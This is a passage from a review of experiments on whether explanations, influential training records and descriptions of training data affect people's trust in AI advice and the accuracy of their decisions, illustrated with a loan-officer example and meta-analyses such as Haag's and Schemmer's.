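Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, came closest, and theirs is the only one of these experiments that used influence functions to choose the records. The 22 participants, mainly researchers and students, each played a water company manager deciding whether to replace a pipe. In each task, Zhou and colleagues told them that a neural network had predicted the pipe would fail next year, and that the network was either 90% or 55% accurate.

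Participants then saw the ten training pipes with the most influence on the prediction, the ten with the least, both sets, or none. Each pipe appeared as a line across several scales, including age, length and whether it had failed in the year in question. The line for the pipe being assessed was red, and thicker lines meant more influence. After each decision, participants rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9. Everyone went through all eight combinations twice, with different pipes.

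Zhou and colleagues found that participants trusted the 90% model significantly more when they saw the top ten pipes than when they saw none. Trust was also higher with the top ten than with the bottom ten, and showing both sets raised it too. For the 55% model, trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Participants trusted the 90% model more than the 55% model whichever display they saw.

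The bottom ten used the same kind of chart as the top ten, so the chart alone can't explain the difference in trust. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to similarity, treating the most influential pipes as the ones most similar to the pipe being assessed. But influential records don't have to resemble the case, as the high earner with six missed payments showed. No group saw pipes chosen purely for similarity, so a simple list of nearest neighbours might have raised trust just as much. The experiment also doesn't show whether the more typical records chosen by RelatIF help people more than those chosen by ordinary influence.

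It is also unclear what the bottom ten were, because influence scores can be negative. If Zhou and colleagues ranked the scores with their signs, the bottom ten were the pipes that counted most against the prediction. Participants who trusted the prediction less after seeing them would have been responding sensibly to evidence against it.

The result for the 55% model is mildly reassuring, since the records did not noticeably increase trust in a model that was little better than chance. But 22 people are too few to rule out a small effect, and these participants knew the model's accuracy, which an applicant may never learn. Zhou and colleagues also did not analyse the replacement decisions, so they measured trust but not reliance.

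The researchers recorded participants' skin conductance and pulse, and suggest that software could use such signals to monitor trust. With the 90% model, some of these measurements fell when participants saw both sets of pipes. However, none of them differed significantly between the 90% and 55% models, despite a clear and large difference in trust ratings. These measurements would therefore be a poor substitute for asking people how much they trust a model.

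A companion paper, *Effects of influence on user trust in predictive decision making* (2019), reports the same finding in nearly the same words, so it is safest to count the two as one experiment.

### Similar training images beside a wrong answer

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) tested nearest neighbours instead of influential records, with far more people. Participants in two online experiments (165 and 184 people) saw handwritten digits, each with a neural network's classification. One group also saw the three training images that the network treated as most similar. The other group saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so both groups had the same amount to look at.

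Ford and colleagues also varied how many of the classifications were wrong, from 3% to 60% in the first experiment and from 4% to 28% in the second. The real network was right about 99% of the time, so they collected its errors from several runs. Participants rated the correctness of each classification from 1 to 5 and, at the end, answered eight questions about their trust in the system.

Trust depended on the error rate. In the first experiment, trust fell sharply as the error rate rose from 3% to 30%, then levelled off. The similar images had no main effect on trust in either experiment, but they raised the average correctness rating for wrong classifications from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. Ratings for right classifications hardly differed.

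In one case the network had read a 6 as a 0, and the three training images were 0s that looked like 6s. Ford and colleagues think such images make a mistake look more acceptable because they show the network working consistently from misleading examples. The effect is small, and ratings below 2 mean that most participants still recognised the errors. However, nearly everyone can read digits, whereas a loan officer can't tell from a file whether the borrower will default. Seeing a few similar past loans could lead her to accept an error that she has no other way to notice.

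An earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane, in which 6 of 30 classifications were wrong, had produced the same pattern. But Ford and colleagues also cite a study by Yang and colleagues (2020) in which 33 participants saw examples beside a program's classifications of tree leaves, and some ways of presenting the examples improved trust. Yang and colleagues asked about trust after each item, while Ford and colleagues asked once at the end. Perhaps examples change how people react to a single decision more than they change their opinion of the whole system. If so, a lender that surveyed its officers only once a year would miss the effect.

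### Radiologists and a model that was wrong half the time

The same risk appears in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), a small study in which six radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. The model's output was wrong for half of the nodules. For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's malignancy rating. For another third, they also saw scores for visual attributes, such as how round the nodule was or how sharp its margin was. For the rest, they saw the rating, the scores and a typical example image for each attribute.

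When the model was right, the radiologists were fairly confident in it regardless of the format. When it was wrong, their confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation. With both scores and example images, their diagnoses were better than with any other format when the model was right, and worse when it was wrong. With scores alone, wrong outputs misled them about as much as with no explanation, which suggests that the images caused the additional errors.

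The study had only six participants, so the result is only suggestive. Each format also had its own 12 nodules, of which only six came with a wrong output, so a few hard cases in one set could have produced the same pattern. The radiologists worked from flat images without the patient's history, which may have made them more likely to follow the model. The study also does not test post-hoc attribution, because the model is interpretable by design and uses its examples to calculate its output.

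The radiologists' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their effects. Three of the six said the example images helped them judge malignancy, but when the model was wrong, diagnoses were worst with the format that included those images.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether extra detail in an explanation could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. As the title indicates, the extra detail led to unjustified support. The fullest explanation included short profiles of similar candidates from the training data, but it also added histograms of the candidate's feature scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the profiles. The approach is still useful because it measured how often participants agreed with the model as well as asking about trust.

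### Describing the training set as a whole

An organisation can also describe its training data without listing individual records. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, wrote such descriptions in question-and-answer form, covering how the data was collected, which groups of people it included, its known problems and its recommended uses. These descriptions are similar to the general account of training data in the ICO's guidance.

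In their main study, 27 people read about four systems. The descriptions of a system that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions contained warning signs, such as small samples and uneven demographics. The descriptions of a university admissions system and a speaker-recognition system showed fairly balanced data. On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for the other two. Responses did not differ significantly between participants with machine-learning experience and beginners.

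Anik and Bunt's study can't establish that people adjusted their trust because of the descriptions they read. The bail system always had the flawed data, and people may distrust a program that recommends bail more than one that recognises voices, whatever data it learned from. The study also had no group without descriptions, so it can't show whether describing the data raises or lowers trust overall.

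The interviews afterwards are better evidence that the content mattered. Of the 27 participants, 22 said their trust depended on what the description contained. One of the others reported trusting the systems more just because somebody had released the information. Another participant said they would have trusted a system more without the description, because they would have assumed a clever algorithm had done the work that paid online workers did. Two-thirds named the demographics of the training data as the most influential part.

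People can also read too much into reassuring figures. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, one participant looked at a chart of the training data and said that a higher curve would make them more confident, because it meant "a big pool of data to pull from". The lender's ten thousand loans would probably reassure people in the same way, even though 400 of the records were badly kept.

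Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, separated the quality of the data from the type of system. They showed 430 people a website that supposedly recognised emotions from faces, although no AI was involved. Half the participants saw a sample of training images with every label correct, and the others saw one with half the labels wrong. All of the participants then rated how credible the training data seemed.

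Next, some participants saw the system classify four faces, while the rest saw no classifications. The unbiased version classified all four correctly. The biased version classified both White faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly. Finally, everyone answered questions about three kinds of trust: cognitive trust (belief that the system is competent and reliable), affective trust (an emotional bond with it) and behavioural trust (willingness to act on its output). The table gives Chen and Sundar's estimates of average cognitive trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, for people who found the training data more or less credible.

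| Perceived credibility of the data | No classifications shown | Unbiased classifications | Biased classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 4.61 | 3.53 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| High | 5.62 | 5.75 | 3.66 |

When people had no other information, their view of the training data had a large effect on their trust. Seeing the model perform well reduced that effect, and seeing it perform in a biased way removed it. This makes sense because a model's errors are better evidence of its competence than a sample of its labels.

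The other two kinds of trust behaved differently. Accurate labels raised perceived credibility by 3.15 points, and each extra point of credibility went with 0.63 more behavioural trust, so the labels accounted for a rise of about 2 points in behavioural trust. Among people who saw the biased classifications, the rise was still between 1.4 and 1.8 points, so those who had seen accurate labels were more willing to follow a system that had just failed on both Black faces. Chen and Sundar warn that this could lead to over-reliance.

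Three limitations of the study call for caution about that contrast. Chen and Sundar assigned the labels at random but not the credibility ratings, so the link between credibility and trust is a correlation between questionnaire answers. After they dropped unsuitable questions, their scale for cognitive trust contained only negatively worded ones, which may partly explain why its results differed. They also measured "behavioural trust" by asking people what they would do, and nobody had to act on the system's output.

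The experiment still suggests that a description of training data is likely to matter most when people have seen none of the model's classifications. A loan applicant who receives one score and never sees the lender's error rate is in a similar position. A tidy description of the loan records used for training could increase her trust considerably, whether or not the model is trustworthy.

### What developers and users ask for

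Most of the people in these experiments had no practical use for the training data. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) is instead based on interviews with ten people who build or use machine-learning systems at work, in fields such as healthcare, human resources and autonomous driving. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports the same ten interviews, with an identical table of participants, and adds a survey of 31 developers.

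None of the ten participants had heard of training-data attribution. The four who only used the systems had trouble knowing when to trust them. One of the four, a doctor, wanted to see training cases similar to the patient's to help with this, but called looking at training data a luxury that takes time. The doctor also said that going back and forth with a system to question its output was "absolutely unrealistic". Chatbot users were more interested in examples that would help them ask better questions.

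The six developers spent much of their time finding and repairing bad data, such as missing values, wrong labels and outdated records. Nguyen and colleagues therefore concluded that developers are the main audience for training-data attribution. That may well be true, but ten people from the researchers' own network are weak evidence for it, and the survey can't confirm it because it included only people who had experience developing models.

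In the survey, each developer investigated one error by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. For each error, they chose whether the tool should measure a training record's importance by removing it, changing its label or giving it more weight. They also chose how many records to see, from one to ten. About 64% of the choices were for ten records, and nobody chose one or two. Some developers said that seeing several records lets them check a hunch about what went wrong, but that they wanted few enough to look through.

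The developers clearly preferred groups of records, but little can be concluded from the number ten, because it was the most the tool offered and asking for more records had no downside. They showed no significant preference among the three measures. Removal accounted for 38% of choices, extra weight for 39% and a changed label for 23%. So none of these developers asked for the leave-one-out effect of a single record, which most attribution methods try to estimate.

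Even a list of ten loan records might include none of the 400 badly kept ones. Nguyen and colleagues recommend grouping records in ways that make sense to the person looking at them, such as by true or predicted class. Grouping by source would be more useful to the lender's developers.

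## Whether explanations raise trust and improve decisions

Many experiments have tested explanations such as lists of important features, but few have tested showing people the training records behind a model's output. An explanation is useful only if it helps users, such as loan officers, tell the model's right advice from its wrong advice. Researchers can't determine this from how much users trust the model or how many of its recommendations they follow.

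### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust questionnaires measure people's general opinion of a system, such as whether it seems dependable, but appropriate reliance depends on individual cases. An officer who knows that the model is right about 80% of applications, and trusts it that much, still doesn't know which fifth of its recommendations to reject. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system highly only because it agrees with them.

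The review covered 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Eight of these reported how often the final decision matched the advice, which is hard to interpret because people can agree with advice without using it. An officer who never looks at the model's recommendations and is right about 70% of applications will agree with about 70% of its right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones, if her errors are unrelated to the model's. To distinguish the advice's influence from chance agreement, 20 of the 22 studies had participants decide alone, then showed them the advice and let them change their decisions.

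Researchers disagree about what to call the results. The table shows the four cases in which the person's initial judgment differs from the advice, with the names used in three approaches.

| Own decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
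| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

The traditional approach, used in ten studies, compares only the advice with the final decision. The appropriateness approach, which dates from 2023 and was also used in ten studies, leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the advice, because those cases can't show whether the advice influenced her. The dominance approach, used in two studies, measures whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. When an officer corrects her mistake after seeing correct advice, this counts as "appropriate reliance" in one study and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, so anyone comparing studies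 has to check the definitions first.

The appropriateness approach yields two percentages. Suppose the officer, deciding alone, is wrong about 20 applications on which the advice is right, and she switches to the advice on 8 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 8/20, or 40%. Suppose she is also right about 10 applications on which the advice is wrong, and she keeps her own decision on 6 of them. Her relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 60%. An explanation that helps her tell good advice from bad should raise at least one of these percentages without lowering the other.

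The review's most common measure was the accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 studies reported. A lender ultimately cares about accuracy, but it can improve while people get worse at spotting wrong advice.

### A hundred applications

Suppose a loan officer approves or rejects 100 applications with advice from a model. Without explanations, she agrees with correct advice 70% of the time and with wrong advice 40%. When the lender adds explanations, these rates rise to 80% and 60%. The table shows the results for a model that is right in 80 cases and for one that is right in 50.

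| Model right in | Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cases | Right advice followed | 56 | 64 |
| | Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 8 |
| | Correct decisions | 68 | 72 |
| 50 cases | Right advice followed | 35 | 40 |
| | Wrong advice rejected | 30 | 20 |
| | Correct decisions | 65 | 60 |

With the better model, explanations lead the officer to make four more correct decisions, although she catches a third fewer of the model's errors. With the worse model, the same change in her behaviour leads to five fewer correct decisions. In both cases she becomes worse at telling right advice from wrong, because the gap between her rates of agreement with right and wrong advice shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20.

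Explanations raise the officer's agreement with right advice by 10 points and with wrong advice by 20, so they increase the number of correct decisions only if the model is right in more than two thirds of cases. A lender that tested explanations with the better model would see accuracy improve. This wouldn't show that its officers understood the model, because an officer who followed it every time, without reading anything, would get 80 decisions right.

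The total also doesn't show what happens to individual applicants. If the model wrongly recommends refusing someone, the chance that the officer will overrule it falls from 60% to 40%, however good the model is on average.

### Explainability and trust across 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* by Atf and Lewis (2025) gives the broadest estimate of the effect on trust. They selected 90 studies from 1,305 search results and found an average correlation of 0.194 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this correlation "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the results section. "Weak" fits the scale they cite, where a moderate correlation starts at 0.3. Squaring 0.194 gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

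A weak correlation can still reflect a noticeable difference between groups. If half the participants in a study saw an explanation and half did not, a correlation of 0.194 would mean that the two groups' average trust ratings differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. That is larger than the effect of explanations on accuracy in the experiments discussed below.

But the correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Atf and Lewis included only studies that reported statistics such as composite reliability, which researchers use to check questionnaires. Some of the correlations therefore probably come from surveys in which the same people rated both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on both.

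The results also varied from study to study. Judging by the spread Atf and Lewis report, the correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. A higher average also doesn't show whether the additional trust went to accurate or inaccurate systems.

### What explanations add to the advice

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled accuracy results from 27 articles. He included only experiments that gave different participants different kinds of help and scored each decision as right or wrong. To compare results across tasks, he divided the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies between participants.

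| Comparison | Average gain, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
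| The same, example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

A confidence interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. For a rough sense of size, we can use the standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points from an experiment on used-car prices, described below. Explained advice then leads to about six more correct decisions in 100 than no help, but only about one more than the same advice without an explanation. Even at the top of the interval, explanations add fewer than two correct decisions per 100. Haag's result therefore makes a large average benefit unlikely for tasks like these, which is more informative than just failing to find an effect.

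The gain of 0.52 is real, but most of it seems to come from the advice. A company that tests explained advice only against unaided staff can easily credit the explanations with what the model's predictions achieved. (Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 does not give the exact contribution of the advice, because the two averages come from partly different experiments.)

The better studies found a smaller gain. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies in these articles as having a low risk of bias, using a standard checklist for randomised trials that covers problems such as poor random assignment and selective reporting. These 17 studies had an average gain of 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a slight loss of accuracy to a gain of about 1.6 correct decisions in 100. When Haag dropped only the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer quite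 significant. His ratings were fairly lenient, since a study could count as low-risk if its only problem was the lack of a published analysis plan.

### Features, examples and counterfactuals

Among the three types of explanation, only feature explanations produced a statistically significant gain. This doesn't show that they work better than examples, because the confidence interval for example-based explanations (−0.14 to 0.27) contains the entire interval for feature explanations. Examples could be harmful on average, or more than twice as helpful as the estimate for features. Haag also tested directly for differences among the three types and found none that were significant (*p* = 0.49).

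Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the case that would have led to a different output, much like the what-if answer that the Court of Justice suggested. In Haag, their average effect on whether people classified cases correctly was close to zero, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21. This isn't a good reason for a lender to abandon them, because the result doesn't show whether they help an applicant who learns that her risk would have been 0.45 without missed payments and wants to know what to do next.

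His results for example-based explanations also provide little evidence about influence functions. He defines such explanations as comparable cases from the data with outcomes similar to the model's prediction, and influential training records are often not comparable in this way.

### An average hides large differences

Haag's figures are close to those of an earlier analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, drew on nine articles and found a gain of 0.59 over no help and a non-significant gain of 0.07 over advice alone. The second figure is based on only 11 comparisons and has a confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.30.

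Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74. This is the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall, whereas a confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect. On the used-car scale, a lender that added explanations could make about seven fewer correct decisions in 100, or eight or nine more.

The larger collection of experiments looks more consistent. Haag estimated that half of the variation in the effect of explanations reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Removing five unusual results lowered this share to 15% and left the average about the same. The effect is probably small in most settings, but a lender cannot know in advance whether its own is an exception. To find out, it would have to compare officers who see the explanations with others who see only the advice.

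### People and models together

The officer in the worked example improved from 68 correct decisions to 72, but the model alone would have made 80. This pattern is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone.

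The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, they performed 0.46 standard deviations better with AI than alone. When the AI was better, people and AI together performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, two of which used models that were 73% accurate. People recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, which was still worse than the model alone. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore advice.

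Explanations made no significant difference to how well the combinations performed. However, this analysis largely compares different experiments, so Haag's comparison of people who did and did not see explanations within the same experiment is better evidence.

A later analysis of generative AI seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers and extract their results. The overall pattern was similar: people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (by 0.35). This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from others in many ways. Their checks on the agents' work were also small.

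Even if the link is real, people may have gained only by following good models more often, as the officer in the worked example did with the better model. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform whichever did better alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyses the 74 papers in their earlier study, found that explanations were associated with such an advantage only when participants also learned the correct answers. This is again a comparison between experiments, so the finding is a hypothesis to test.

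### Following right and wrong advice

When a model is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues avoided this effect by using AI that was about as accurate as the participants, so more agreement would help only if people agreed in the right cases. The tasks involved book reviews, beer reviews and questions from the US law-school admission test.

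Participants who received AI advice outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone, so they must have combined their own judgment with the advice to some extent. Explanations did not increase this advantage, but did make participants more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

A more recent experiment measured the two kinds of agreement separately. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience buying or assessing used cars to judge whether an asking price was reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers, and the advice was right for 75% of the listings. Half the participants also saw short explanations that the model generated to support its advice.

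| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations significantly increased how often participants followed correct advice. The small drop in how often they rejected wrong advice could easily be due to chance. At these rates, participants would make about 62 correct decisions per 100 listings without explanations and 65 with them, compared with 75 if they always followed the advice.

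Without explanations, participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong, following 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong. Explanations did not measurably improve this ability, and Mishra and colleagues warn against taking the gain in accuracy as evidence that they did.

Explanations may have made participants worse at detecting errors. Each participant saw only about four listings with wrong advice, so the estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval roughly allows the rate of rejecting wrong advice to have fallen from 40% to 32% or risen to 44%. The gain in overall accuracy, about three percentage points, is also uncertain. It passed the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had planned, but the experiment was only large enough to reliably detect effects of 3.7 points or more.

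These explanations were sentences written by a language model rather than attribution scores, and they may not have been faithful. A second part of the experiment was closer to feature attribution. Along with the overall advice, some participants saw the model's assessment based on the photographs alone and its assessment based on the specifications alone. Mishra and colleagues expected this to help people notice doubtful advice when the two assessments conflicted.

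Showing the assessments changed almost nothing when they conflicted. When the assessments agreed, participants followed correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time either way. Both assessments also came from the same model, so both could contain the same mistake.

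Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points on the listings where the assessments agreed, much as in the worked example with the better model. If participants had behaved the same way with a model that was right only half the time, their accuracy would have fallen by about 1.7 points.

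## Why explanations often fail to expose wrong advice, and what helps

On average, adding an explanation to advice leads to only about one more correct decision in 100. Researchers have proposed several reasons. A loan officer, for example, may barely look at the explanation, or it may contain nothing she can check. She may be able to check it but decide it isn't worth her time, or she may know too little about lending to notice that something is wrong. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer layout won't help an officer whose explanation gives her nothing to check.

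### Explanations that people barely use

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether people notice a bad explanation. They asked 1,058 online participants to guess the ages of people in photographs, usually with a neural network's guess beside the picture. Some participants also saw a saliency map of one of three kinds:

- Strong maps used integrated gradients to explain the network that had made the guess, and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face.
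- Spurious maps came from another network, which had learned from photographs with backgrounds brightened according to the person's age. They often highlighted the wall behind the person.
- Random maps highlighted a patch near the edge of the picture, whatever it showed.

The guess always came from the same network, so only the quality of the explanation differed.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
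|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and strong map | 8.0 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from a network introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 |

Seeing the network's guess made people more accurate, but adding a map of any kind made no significant difference. People who were instead given a name and a picture for the network, which revealed nothing about how it worked, had the same average error as those shown the strong maps.

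Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's, which is closer to what other researchers call reliance. Faulty maps did not significantly lower this trust, even when the network's guess was far off. Participants gave the explanations an average of 5.37 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable when the maps were strong, and 4.71 when they were random. One participant noticed that the network had done badly at finding faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

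That participant's reasoning was sensible, because it is easier to judge whether a face looks about 40 than to judge a heat map. A moderate effect also remains possible, because each group had only about 83 people. The results are compatible with random maps moving people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the network's.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of inattention. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would drop out, saw an AI suggestion, and then chose again. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Most participants also saw an explanation of which features had mattered, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. One explanation included a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

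In that case, the suggestion matched what the participants had already chosen. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them. An officer who makes the same mistake as the model is therefore especially unlikely to study the explanation that might reveal the mistake.

Reading for longer did not reliably help either. Participants took four times as long over text explanations as over suggestions without explanations. When the AI disagreed with participants who had no previous experience of AI, they switched to its suggestion 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. Participants with experience switched 51% of the time if it was right and 37% if it was wrong, so they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but they also rejected more good advice.

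Spillner and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. The groups with text and bar charts also took part in a later round with a different model, so comparing them with the no-explanation condition gives weaker evidence than it appears to. The comparison between experienced and inexperienced readers of the same text doesn't have this problem, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

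### Explanations that cannot settle the question

Even an attentive reader may learn nothing from an explanation about whether the advice is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. For example, if a program identifies the reachable exit of a maze and draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall without understanding how the program found the route.

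Unlike a route to an exit, a loan explanation doesn't let the officer check the advice. She may learn that missed payments added 0.375 to the applicant's risk, and this may be a perfectly faithful account of the model, but nobody can check whether the applicant will default until the loan has run its course. On this view, an explanation can also be useful without being faithful, since a route would prove that the exit was reachable even if it had nothing to do with how the program chose that exit.

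The argument fits the age-guessing results well, since a map that highlights wrinkles can't show whether somebody is 45 or 55. But it is too strong if it means that an explanation is useful only when it proves the answer. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and its explanation looks odd in 10 of the 20 wrong cases and 8 of the 80 right ones. An officer who overrules the model exactly when the explanation looks odd gets 82 decisions right, although she can't verify any of them. If the explanation looked odd in 12 of the right cases instead of 8, she would get only 78 right, fewer than the model alone.

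An explanation can also draw attention to a fact the officer can check. If it lists two missed payments but the bank statements show that the applicant made both, the officer has found an error in the input without knowing whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld's argument is about people who make decisions with advice, and it doesn't apply in the same way to an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postcode, because a faithful explanation would answer that question.

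### The effort of checking

An officer who could check the advice may still decide that checking takes too long. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and the model is wrong in one case out of five. She would spend 100 minutes, on average, for each error she found. If the explanation led her straight to the relevant document and the check took two minutes, she would spend ten minutes per error.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants. People solved mazes with a simulated AI that told them which exit to take. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, presumably because people could find the exit themselves with little effort. They reduced it in hard mazes, where checking a route took much less effort than finding one. How hard the explanation was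 to use and how much money people could earn also affected how often they followed wrong advice.

These results suggest that explanations sometimes fail because reading them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They also show that carelessness alone doesn't explain over-reliance, since the same person might reasonably check one recommendation and accept another. However, a maze is about the best possible case for an explanation, because a correct route proves that the answer is right. A shorter explanation of a loan score would take less time to read, but the loan officer still couldn't tell from it whether the applicant will repay.

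### What readers already know

People also compare explanations with their own beliefs. Valerie Chen, Vera Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, asked participants to think aloud while using AI advice on two prediction tasks. The researchers compared feature explanations with examples of similar cases, and found that participants overruled the advice because of intuitions about the outcome, about which features should matter, or about the AI's limits. A loan officer might feel sure that an applicant will repay, object that a postcode shouldn't count, or suspect that the model handles self-employed people badly.

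In this study, feature explanations increased over-reliance and did not improve decisions. Examples led to better decisions, and people who saw them outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. A likely reason is that a list of features often contains things readers already consider relevant, such as education when predicting income, so it seems right even when the prediction is wrong. An example is a separate case with its own details, so readers can notice when it doesn't resemble the case being assessed.

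Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, describe these results more cautiously. They say that examples improved accuracy on the income task only when the AI was right, and that the increase in over-reliance with feature explanations was only a trend. They also cite an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues in which examples led to more over-reliance than features or rules when the AI was wrong but confident.

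In their own experiment, 288 people in six groups each judged eight loan applications. One group had no AI, one received only AI advice, and the other four received the advice with an explanation, which was either SHAP scores, three similar past applications, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals. The advice was right for five of the eight applications.

None of the explanations led to significantly better accuracy than the others or than advice alone. According to the abstract, counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the *p*-value of 0.015 was above the 0.01 threshold that the researchers had set for their main tests, and direct comparisons between the groups showed no significant differences.

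The examples may have failed partly because they left out the true outcomes. Cau and Spano showed only the model's prediction beside each similar application, so participants could see whether the model treated similar people alike but not whether it had been right about them. A lender knows which past borrowers repaid and could easily show this. The participants also had little experience with loans, so they probably had few useful intuitions.

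They did respond strongly to the model's stated confidence. The odds that they agreed with the advice were more than three times as high when confidence was high. But the high-confidence advice was right in only two of four applications, and the low-confidence advice in three of four. A confidence score can therefore mislead people about the cases they see, although this result doesn't show how reliable the model's confidence was in general, because the researchers chose the cases to include many errors.

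### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations expose wrong advice to experts, who know which features should matter. In their randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct.

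The clinicians then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of them also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray.

| Help | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

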